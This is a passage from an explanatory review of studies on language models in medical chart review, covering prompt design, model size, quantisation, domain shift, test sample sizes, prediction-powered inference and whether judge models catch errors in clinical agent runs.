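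This was a weak test of reasoning because the model used only about 100 reasoning tokens per question. The researchers also cut each record to 8,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 tokens. Most errors were failures to answer. Basu found no improvement with four times as much text, but even that may be a small part of a long chart.

*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) reports small gains from Qwen's reasoning mode on medical exam questions. In *Prediction of 12-Week Remission in Patients With Depressive Disorder*, raising OpenAI o1's reasoning effort from low to high increased balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) only from 61% to 63%, while more than doubling the cost.

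Written reasoning can still help when a task requires many small operations on facts the model already has, as it did when GPT-4o counted table rows. However, the written reasons may not explain the verdict. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) tested 14 models on medical benchmarks and found that corrupting the written reasoning did not change their accuracy.

### Rephrasing the question

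*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on the records of 183 patients who had undergone breast cancer screening or treatment. An oncologist had answered up to 21 questions about each patient, such as which breast was affected and whether drug treatment came before surgery. The models received the whole record and a list of permitted answers. Llama-3.1-70B, released in 2024, answered 95.3% of 1,664 questions correctly.

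The researchers then reworded each question and asked it again. Llama's accuracy hardly changed, at 94.2%, but some individual answers did. After expert review, 35 questions had a correct answer in one wording and a wrong answer in the other. For 16 of them, about 1% of all the questions, the wrong answer was a clinically significant error. The researchers had switched off randomness, so the change in wording must have caused these differences.

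An oncologist also reviewed the 78 answers to the original questions that the scoring software had marked wrong. Of these, 15 were right, 15 contained harmless errors and 48 contained clinically significant errors. Those 48 were 2.9% of all answers, which is probably a minimum because nobody reviewed the answers that the software had marked right.

The model would probably score below 95.3% across all the questions a hospital might ask. The oncologist had labelled 1,927 items twice, two months apart, and the researchers dropped the 12.6% on which the two labels differed, which were presumably the most ambiguous. If the model had matched the first label on half of these, its overall accuracy would have been about 90%.

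A newer model also seemed fairly insensitive to prompt wording. In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers (2026) asked GPT-5.2 which of 17 kinds of symptom and sign appeared in each of 100 notes. Its macro-F1 was 0.80, close to that of a pre-medical student and below that of a senior neurologist, who had also settled the disputed labels. Changing the length of the definitions and rules made only a modest difference, but the researchers tested this on just 10 notes.

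The constrained infection prompt and KEEPER's reminder that a code is not proof of disease both changed the instructions for applying a rule. They affected accuracy far more than the Finnish paraphrases, which only reworded the question.

### Examples and smaller questions

*Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of prompting 15 open models on pathology and radiology reports from hospitals in the Netherlands, the UK and the Czech Republic. The most successful method, called a prompt graph, splits the task into smaller questions, with each answer determining the next question. For example, it includes a question about a tumour's grade only if the model has already found a tumour.

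The researchers ranked the methods for each of 105 combinations of model and report set. The prompt graph came first in 37 combinations, prompting with three solved examples in 28, chain-of-thought prompting with worked examples in 10, and a plain zero-shot prompt in only 6.

The prompt graph beat the zero-shot prompt by an average of 12.7% in the combinations where it did best of all the methods. A hospital using it everywhere should expect a smaller gain, because this average leaves out the combinations where another method did better. The prompt graph also took about 38 seconds per report, compared with 4.5 seconds for the prompt with three examples.

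In the Finnish study, neither a single solved example nor a longer explanation of the task helped consistently. Most changes were within a point or two.

### Model size, specialisation and installation

In the European study, models with 4 billion parameters or fewer did much worse than larger ones, but size made little difference above that. With the best prompt for each model, the smallest models scored 0.57 on average, compared with 0.77 for those with 8 to 27 billion parameters and 0.78 for those with over 150 billion. Models specialised for medicine averaged 0.73, so they had no advantage over general models.

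In the Finnish results, model size had a larger effect within one model family. Llama 3.1 answered 79.9% of questions correctly with 8 billion parameters and 95.3% with 70 billion. But Qwen3-4B, a newer model half the size of the smaller Llama, reached 91.1%. Models specialised for medicine or Finnish again had no consistent advantage.

A small model can be good enough when the text is short and the question is simple. *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models* (Pak, Kanjilal and colleagues, 2025) studied 104,248 patients with possible infection at five Massachusetts hospitals. Llama 3 8B, without fine-tuning, listed up to ten current symptoms from the present-illness section of each admission note. The typical prompt had 436 tokens. The researchers then matched the model's words to a list of 404 symptoms and compared the results with physicians' labels.

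| | Llama 3 8B against the first physician | First physician against the second |
|---|---|---|
| Notes compared | 303 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Sensitivity | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 68.4% | 76.6% |
| Kappa | 0.69 | 0.73 |

The 99.3% accuracy is uninformative because marking all 404 symptoms as absent from every note would have been right about 99% of the time. The other rows show that the model agreed with a physician almost as well as another physician did. Asking about five symptoms at a time did not improve the results, which suggests that splitting up a task helps less when the task is already simple.

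How a hospital installs a model can matter more than the model's size. Quantisation reduces the memory a model needs by storing its weights with fewer bits. In the Finnish study, 4-bit storage cut the memory Llama-3.1-70B needed by nearly two thirds and lowered its accuracy from 95.3% to 92.1%. With 8-bit storage, which should be more precise, accuracy fell to 65.1%. Qwen3-30B lost only about one percentage point with either 4-bit or 8-bit storage. This suggests a fault in how the software handled particular models, which a hospital would find only by testing the version it installed.

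Newer models are not always better at following strict formats. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* compared 12 models on lung disease notes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro did worse than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that the newer models' training may have conflicted with the strict output rules.

### Language and type of report

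Spaanderman and colleagues asked the same questions about soft-tissue tumours in English and Dutch reports. The best model scored 0.76 in English and 0.70 in Dutch. Language may not have caused the gap, because the two sets of reports came from different hospitals and described different patients, and human annotators also agreed with each other less on the Dutch reports (0.68 compared with 0.73). On Czech sarcoma reports, the best model scored 0.76, close to the human agreement of 0.78.

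The evaluation provides little evidence about radiology in general, because only one of its report sets, the brain scan reports, came from radiology. The best model scored 0.85 on that set, within the range of 0.70 to 0.95 for the pathology sets.

The scores depended more on which fact the model had to find. In the Dutch melanoma reports, the best model scored 0.98 on the amount of cancer in the lymph nodes, which a report usually states directly. It scored 0.30 on whether the report was a revision, while human annotators scored 0.59. The Finnish models did worst on whether treatment came before surgery, which requires putting two events in order. Their accuracy on that question ranged from 4.7% to 98.7%.

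### Moving to another specialty

A system may also face notes from a different department. *Bridging the Domain Divide* (Karacan, Di Eugenio and Thornton, 2026) tested this by having models label each line of a note with its section. Sections matter in chart review because a heart attack listed under "past medical history" is different from one under "assessment and plan". The researchers trained small models on MIMIC-III, a public collection of records from intensive care patients, and tested them on 100 obstetric notes from Chicago. They compared these models with larger general models given only instructions and a short example of the output format.

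The table shows weighted F1, which gives common sections more weight.

| Model | MIMIC-III notes | Obstetric notes |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, trained | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| BiomedBERT with a layer that tracks the order of sections, trained | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3-70B, not trained on the task | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-7B, not trained on the task | 0.23 | 0.49 |

The trained models were clearly better on the type of notes in their training data, and Llama 3.3-70B was clearly better on the obstetric notes. Llama's score rose from 0.64 on the MIMIC-III notes to 0.86 on the obstetric notes, but it had to choose among 51 section labels for the MIMIC-III notes and only 28 for the obstetric ones, so the increase does not show that it was better at interpreting obstetric notes.

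The general models sometimes invented section names, such as "substance-abuse" for text that belonged under social history. Mistral-7B did this on 17.6% of the obstetric lines and Llama 3.3-70B on 0.09%. The researchers used GPT-4o to match the invented names to valid ones before calculating these scores, but Llama 3.3-70B scored 0.86 even without this correction.

The fine-tuned psychiatric models lost much less when they moved to a second hospital, but they stayed within one specialty.

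### Choosing which facts to include

*From Many to Meaningful* (Kabir and Munira, 2027) compared how well four models identified chronic kidney disease from a full list of facts about each person and from a shorter selection. The models received no training or examples for the task. Both lists left out the blood and urine tests that define the disease, so the models had to estimate it from other facts, such as age and a history of diabetes. The table shows balanced accuracy for 284 people in a community survey in Bangladesh.

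| Model | All 24 facts | Selected facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B | 62% | 78% |
| Mistral 7B | 56% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70% | 77% |
| Llama 3 8B | 50% | 54% |

An earlier machine-learning analysis of the same survey had selected the facts, so labelled data from these people influenced the result. A public dataset of 400 patients from India is a fairer test of the shorter list. On that dataset, the shorter list raised Mistral's balanced accuracy from 53% to 85% and Llama 3's from 50% to 76%, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed.

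The two large gains had different causes. Mistral became better at ranking patients by risk, and its AUROC rose from 82% to 93%. Llama 3 had already ranked them well with all the facts (92%) but had answered "no" for nearly everyone. The shorter list lowered its AUROC to 85% but made it answer "yes" more often. A different cut-off on Llama 3's original scores might have worked better than removing facts.

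A third dataset, from the United Arab Emirates, can't distinguish good models from bad ones because all 56 patients had the disease. When given all the facts, Mistral scored 100%, as would a model that always answered "yes", and Llama 3 scored 0%, as would a model that always answered "no".

The balanced accuracy of a conventional model trained on the Bangladeshi survey fell from 90% in Bangladesh to 79% in India, where zero-shot GPT-4o-mini reached 88%. GPT-4o-mini may have had an advantage, because the Indian dataset has been public since 2015 and could have been in its training text.

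### Ranking the effects

The next table ranks the conditions by the largest effect each had in these studies. A point is one percentage point, or 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the studies used different tasks and measures, only large gaps between rows are meaningful.

| What changed | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Facts selected instead of all facts, kidney screening | From almost no change to 32 points gained |
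| Easiest instead of hardest question, Finnish records | 31 points higher on average across models |
| Trained model moved from MIMIC-III to obstetrics | 12 to 30 points lost |
| Model with 4 billion parameters or fewer instead of 8 to 27 billion | 20 points lost |
| Step-by-step instruction added | Usually a loss, from under 1 point to about 9 |
| Qwen3's reasoning mode switched on | 2 to 6 points gained |
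| Dutch reports instead of English | 6 points lower, with human agreement 5 points lower |
| Question rephrased, Llama-3.1-70B | 1 point lost |
| Model with over 150 billion parameters instead of 8 to 27 billion | 1 point gained |

Clearer instructions for applying a rule also had one of the largest effects, raising GPT-5.1's accuracy on the infection cases by 17 points. Record length had little effect on the best models on the Finnish records, which lost less than 4 points between the shortest and longest quarters of records. But the median Finnish record had 1,792 words, far fewer than the Stanford cancer charts.

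The studies' results differ most on step-by-step prompting. Wu and colleagues used a brief generic instruction and nearly always found that accuracy fell, while Spaanderman and colleagues added worked examples and sometimes found that it rose. The examples may explain the difference, but the tasks also differed.

The results on model size are easier to reconcile. An 8-billion-parameter Llama matched physicians at identifying symptoms in short passages but did much worse than the 70-billion-parameter version on whole Finnish records. Most of the "small" models in the European study had 24 or 27 billion parameters, so their good results do not show that an 8-billion-parameter model would be enough for a long record.

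Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025. Wu and colleagues found that stronger models lost less accuracy from step-by-step prompting, and GPT-4o-mini gained less from the selected facts than Qwen-3 and Mistral did. The leading models of late 2026 are therefore probably less sensitive to changes in prompt and input, though none of these studies tested them.

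## How many labelled records are still needed

Hospitals and researchers use labelled records to train a model, improve a prompt, measure accuracy, and check later whether accuracy has fallen. Zero-shot use removes only the need for training labels. Using labels to improve the prompt becomes optional, although many of the best zero-shot results depended on it. A hospital still needs labels to measure and monitor accuracy, whatever kind of model it uses.

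### The labels behind a zero-shot result

GPT-4 used KEEPER's summaries to judge 25,000 possible arthritis patients without any training for the task, but Schuemie and colleagues needed 1,828 human reviews to develop and test the method.

| Purpose | Patients | Reviewers per patient | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving the prompt | 358 | 1 | 358 |
| Test on hospital patients | 80 | 4 | 320 |
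| First test on insurance patients | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Second test on insurance patients | 150 | 5 | 750 |

The researchers used about a fifth of the reviews for the prompt and the rest to measure accuracy. Four or five people judged each test patient, so the 1,470 test reviews covered only 310 patients. This let the researchers compare GPT-4 with the normal range of human opinion, but it left only 20 or 25 patients per disease in each test. Fine-tuning might have worked better, but Schuemie and colleagues say the large training set it needed would have cost too much and taken too long.

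### How precise is a test?

If a model is right on a share *p* of *n* labelled records, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

This formula is unreliable when *n* is small or *p* is close to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out that the interval has no width when a model gets everything right, even though ten correct answers out of ten don't prove that it never makes mistakes.

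An exact interval avoids this problem. Its lower limit is the true rate at which a model would have a 2.5% chance of doing at least as well as observed, and its upper limit is the true rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of doing at least as badly. If a model finds all 146 cases, the lower limit *L* satisfies *L*<sup>146</sup> = 0.025, so *L* is 97.5%.

| Result | Usual formula | Exact interval |
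|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 found 16 of 20 central-line infections | 62% to 98% | 56% to 94% |
| GPT-4o-mini found 146 of 146 surgical infections | 100% to 100% | 97.5% to 100% |
| The San Diego system agreed with experts on 92% of 301 sepsis cases | 89% to 95% | 88% to 95% |

A model that finds 16 of 20 infections could therefore be missing almost half of all infections, or only about one in 17. *Utility of a Large Language Model for Identifying Central Line-Associated Bloodstream Infections* (Rodriguez-Nava, Egoryan and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract on the same study, gives a similar interval for sensitivity, 57.6% to 92.9%. But its interval for specificity, 33.3% to 86.5%, can't be right for 7 correct answers out of 20, which give an exact interval of 15% to 59%.

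These intervals account only for chance, so the sepsis interval leaves out any bias from showing the experts the system's verdicts.

Rearranging the usual formula gives the number of records needed for a chosen margin of error *m*:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

*MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) used this calculation for a dataset of facts extracted from hospital discharge summaries. The researchers expected 80% accuracy and wanted a margin of 6 percentage points, which required 171 cases for each section of the summaries. Halving the margin to 3 points would have required 683. Three doctors reviewed the cases after the researchers had stopped changing the system. Reviewing 171 cases would take 214 hours at the average of 75 minutes that Stanford's infection preventionists spent on each bloodstream case.

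### Finding enough cases of a rare condition

For sensitivity, *n* is the number of true cases, not the number of records. With 100 true cases and a sensitivity of 90%, the margin of error is about 6 points. If 1.4% of records contain the condition, as GPT-4 found in the arthritis sample, reviewers would have to read about 7,100 random records to find 100 cases, which would cost more than $700,000 at $100 per review.

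A much smaller random sample would give only a rough estimate of an algorithm's sensitivity. Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues (2024), in *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms*, give the example of a condition that affects 2% of patients. A random sample of 500 would contain about ten cases. If an algorithm found nine of them, its true sensitivity could be from about 60% to nearly 100%.

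Stratified sampling reduces the number of reviews by dividing the records into groups and reviewing a larger share of the records in groups likely to contain cases. According to *A strategy for validation of variables*, deliberately choosing cases and non-cases in this or a similar way is often the only feasible design for a rare condition. The results need reweighting, as in the arthritis example.

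Another example from Bhasin and colleagues shows why reweighting matters. An algorithm flags 100 of 1,100 patients, and reviewers check 50 flagged and 50 unflagged patients. They find 49 true cases among the flagged patients and 3 among the others. Without reweighting, the algorithm seems to have found 49 of 52 cases, a sensitivity of 94%. But each flagged patient in the sample represents two patients and each unflagged one represents 20, so the algorithm found an estimated 98 of 158 cases, a sensitivity of 62%.

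Bhasin and colleagues give an interval of 55% to 68% for that estimate, which is much too narrow because the 60 missed cases are extrapolated from three patients. The exact interval for 3 of 50 is about 1.3% to 16.5%, which means 13 to 165 missed cases and a sensitivity of 37% to 89%.

Dividing the unflagged records into smaller groups can help. In an invented example, 1,400 of 100,000 records contain the condition, and the model finds 90% of them.

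| Group | Records | True cases | Records reviewed | Cases reviewers would expect to find | Weight of each case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 2,000 | 1,260 | 300 | 189 | 6.7 |
| Not flagged, but with a related symptom, test or drug | 5,000 | 130 | 1,200 | 31 | 4.2 |
| All others | 93,000 | 10 | 500 | 0.05 | 186 |

If the researchers are right that the last group contains almost no cases, these 2,000 reviews measure sensitivity about as precisely as 7,100 random ones. But the 500 reviews in that group are too few to confirm this. Even if they turn up no cases, the rate in the group could be as high as 0.7%. That would mean about 680 missed cases and would lower the sensitivity from 90% to 61%.

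### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

Researchers often need a total more than a verdict on each patient. For example, they may want to know what share of surgical patients had kidney injury. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to estimate such figures from many model labels and a small number of human ones. Their estimate is

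*θ̂* = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*X̃*<sub>*j*</sub>) − (1/*n*) Σ (*f*(*X*<sub>*i*</sub>) − *Y*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Here *f* is the model's label (1 for yes, 0 for no) and *Y* is the human label. The first term is the share of yes answers on *N* records that only the model has labelled. The second term, called the rectifier, is the model's average error on *n* records that people have labelled too. The 95% interval is

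*θ̂* ± 1.96 × √(*σ*²<sub>*f*−*Y*</sub>/*n* + *σ*²<sub>*f*</sub>/*N*)

where *σ*²<sub>*f*−*Y*</sub> is the variance of the model's errors and *σ*²<sub>*f*</sub> the variance of its labels. The method adapts an old technique from survey sampling.

Suppose a model labels 20,000 records and answers yes for 22%. Reviewers then label a random sample of 400 other records, which the model has also labelled.

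| | Reviewer: yes | Reviewer: no |
|---|---|---|
| Model: yes | 72 | 16 |
| Model: no | 8 | 304 |

The model labelled 88 of the 400 records "yes" and the reviewers labelled 80 "yes", so the model overestimated the rate by 8/400, or 2 percentage points. Subtracting this from 22% gives an estimate of 20%, with a margin of 2.5 points. The 400 human labels alone would also give 20%, but with a margin of 3.9 points. Reducing the margin to 2.5 points without the model would take about 1,000 human reviews.

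The saving depends on how closely the model's labels follow the human ones. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that when the model has labelled far more records than people have, the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction of about *R*², the squared correlation between the two sets of labels. This applies to a refined version of the method that gives less weight to a less accurate model. The next table applies this formula to two invented cases and two earlier studies.

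| Model | Share with the condition | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury example | 20% | 90% | 95% | 67% |
| Same accuracy, rare condition | 1.4% | 90% | 95% | 17% |
| Urinary infections, GPT-4o with CLEAR and rules | 32% | 90.0% | 93.5% | 68% |
| Surgical infections, GPT-4o-mini | 2.8% | 100% | 69.4% | 6% |

The surgical screen tested by Miranti and colleagues found every known infection, but it would save hardly any reviews for this purpose because most of its positive labels were wrong. Without the refinement, using a model can make the estimate worse. For the condition that affects 1.4% of patients, the original method would need about 3.5 times as many human labels as using no model.

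*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) lists chart review among the method's uses and explains when its results are valid. The labelled and unlabelled records must come from the same population, so a hospital can't label only its easiest charts. The labels must also be separate from those used to develop the model. In the paper's test on housing prices, reusing the model's development data made the confidence intervals too narrow. Revising a prompt using the labelled charts would cause the same kind of problem.

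The method corrects the model's labels towards those of the human reviewers, so any mistakes the reviewers make remain in the estimate. It also can't identify which of a hospital's patients had an infection.

### Learning from mistakes without retraining

A small number of labels can also improve a system without changing its weights or having a person rewrite the prompt. Ghaffari, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LearnActCoder* on medical billing, where each discharge summary needs diagnosis and procedure codes. One copy of GPT-5 proposes the codes, and a second copy, called the judge, rejects those the summary doesn't support.

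The system first coded 25 labelled notes, and its answers differed from the billing records 1,028 times. GPT-5 turned these differences into short written lessons. Lessons about missed codes went into the prompt of the copy that proposes codes, and lessons about wrong codes went into the judge's prompt. The table shows the average F1 score per note for the same notes with and without the lessons.

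| Notes | Type of code | Without lessons | With lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 from MIMIC-III | Procedures | 11.5% | 17.4% |
| 150 from MIMIC-III | Diagnoses | 41.1% | 42.6% |
| 250 from the newer MIMIC-IV | Procedures | 13.6% | 15.4% |
| 250 from the newer MIMIC-IV | Diagnoses | 39.8% | 40.8% |

Only the improvement in procedure codes on MIMIC-III was statistically significant. For diagnoses on MIMIC-IV, the lessons raised positive predictive value by 4.2 points and lowered sensitivity by 3.1, so they mainly made the system more selective. A single call to GPT-5, without a judge or lessons, scored 41.1% on those diagnoses, about the same as the complete system.

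The form of the lessons may matter. On the MIMIC-III procedure codes, the system scored only 12.1% when given raw examples of the same mistakes, although the researchers did not test whether that difference could be due to chance.

GPT-5 classified about a quarter of the differences as involving information that was apparently missing from the note, and more lessons would not help with those. Ghaffari and colleagues have not tested whether the lessons still work with a different model, or what happens when they become outdated. For example, a lesson about an infection definition could cause errors after CDC changes the definition.

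These labels were cheap because the codes were already in the database, unlike the expert verdicts that most chart review requires.

### Choosing which records people review

Reviewers can save time by concentrating on the patients the model is uncertain about, such as the 202 of 9,750 in OHDSI's diabetes example. A hospital could also review a random one in 50 of the other 9,548 patients, counting each mistake found as 50, to estimate how many mistakes the model made with high certainty. This would bring the total to about 393 reviews.

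*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to several models with different costs. Its method works within a fixed budget and selects which models to run on each record, so it can save an expensive model for cases where it is worth the cost. It requests human labels more often where the models' answers leave more uncertainty, and reweights the results to keep the estimate unbiased.

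This approach works best if the model's mistakes are mostly among its uncertain answers. If the model is often wrong when it is highly certain, the estimate remains unbiased, but a few heavily weighted mistakes can make it very imprecise.

### Can a second model replace the human checker?

Having another model check the answers would be cheaper still. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, November 2026) tested this with 193 correct runs in a simulated record system, on tasks such as checking a potassium result and ordering a replacement dose. Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies of these runs, each with one known error, such as the wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory check. Six open models then judged the correct and faulty runs separately.

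The score is the share of faulty runs the judges flagged minus the share of matching correct runs they flagged. A judge that flags everything scores 0, and a perfect judge scores 1.

| Information given to the judges | Score when the error left the final answer unchanged | Score when it changed the answer | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Actions added | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
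| Replies from the record system added | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Written reasoning added | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

A judge that saw only the final answer could not have detected an error that left the answer unchanged, because the correct and faulty versions looked identical. Similarly, a model that checks a chart-review verdict without seeing the chart can judge whether the explanation is consistent, but not whether the model that wrote it overlooked a note.

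Even with all the information, the judges detected only 49% of cases in which the agent reported a value that contradicted the record, the kind of error most relevant to chart review. Ghafouri read 40 of the judges' explanations for passing faulty runs, and nine identified the contradiction but still rated the run safe. Medical training did not help MedGemma, a medical version of the general model Gemma 3, which was the only judge to miss any tenfold overdoses, missing four of nine.

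Adding more judges made little difference because they tended to miss the same errors. The best single judge scored 0.81 and all six together about 0.85. Combining a majority vote of the judges with a rule-based checker worked better. The vote caught 87% of the errors, the checker 71%, and the two together 97%. However, the correct runs Ghafouri selected had all passed the checker, so the test could not measure how often the checker raises false alarms.

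False alarms would also be a problem in routine use. Only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct if 1% of runs contained an error, and 63% if 5% did. The leading models of late 2026 would probably be better judges than these open models, but they would still need access to the record.

A second model can therefore help decide which cases people should check, but it can't show how many errors both models miss.

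Using a model to select the test cases can also distort the results. In *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026), which covers stroke care, some labels did not match the text of the reports, partly because the staff who assigned the labels had also used tables. The researchers therefore scored the other models only on items for which Llama 3.3-70B had given a valid answer. This removes questions that can't be answered from the text, but it could also remove difficult ones that Llama failed to answer and another model might have got wrong.

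### Checking for later decline

A system's accuracy can fall when the supplier changes the model, an agency revises the rule or doctors write their notes differently. A hospital can retest the system on the same labelled records whenever the model changes, which requires no new labels. It needs newly labelled records to check the effects of the other two changes, because old records don't show how doctors write now and a revised rule may make some of the old labels wrong.

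Small monthly samples take a long time to reveal a decline in accuracy. If a system's accuracy fell from 92% to 85%, a hospital would need about 140 new reviews to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. At 20 cases a month, the number that San Diego's hospitals must report for SEP-1, collecting those reviews would take seven months.

Boussina and colleagues report that San Diego has replaced its outside abstractors with the AI system and human reviewers, but they say the system's long-term sustainability still needs confirmation. If the reviewers see the system's verdict first, the hospital would also need someone to score some charts without seeing it.

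### Does medical AI now need less data?

Using a language model without fine-tuning often removes the need for labelled training records. A hospital with 50 rules no longer has to build 50 training sets before it can try a model on them.

Testing a model can take more labelled records than training it. The substance-use researchers fine-tuned their models on 804 sentences and tested them on 6,443. RECTIFIER needed no fine-tuning, but its developers still used 2,276 labelled patients, most of them to measure accuracy. Zero-shot use saves the training labels, but a fine-tuned model would need a similar test, so the total number of labels falls by less than the term "zero-shot" suggests.

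Some of the work also moves from labelling records to recording medical knowledge. Someone has to explain what counts as a dietary supplement, or check the 481 codes that a model drafted for KEEPER's diabetes example. Hospitals can share this work more easily than patient records. Accuracy figures transfer less well between hospitals because they depend on local notes and patients. Miranti and colleagues, for example, say it is unclear whether their prompt would find every infection elsewhere.

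Hospitals will still need test labels as models improve, and they will need more of them to prove that a model is very accurate. To show that a model misses fewer than 1% of surgical infections, a hospital would have to test it on about 370 confirmed infections, more than twice the 146 that Stanford's staff found in a year, and the model would have to find every one.
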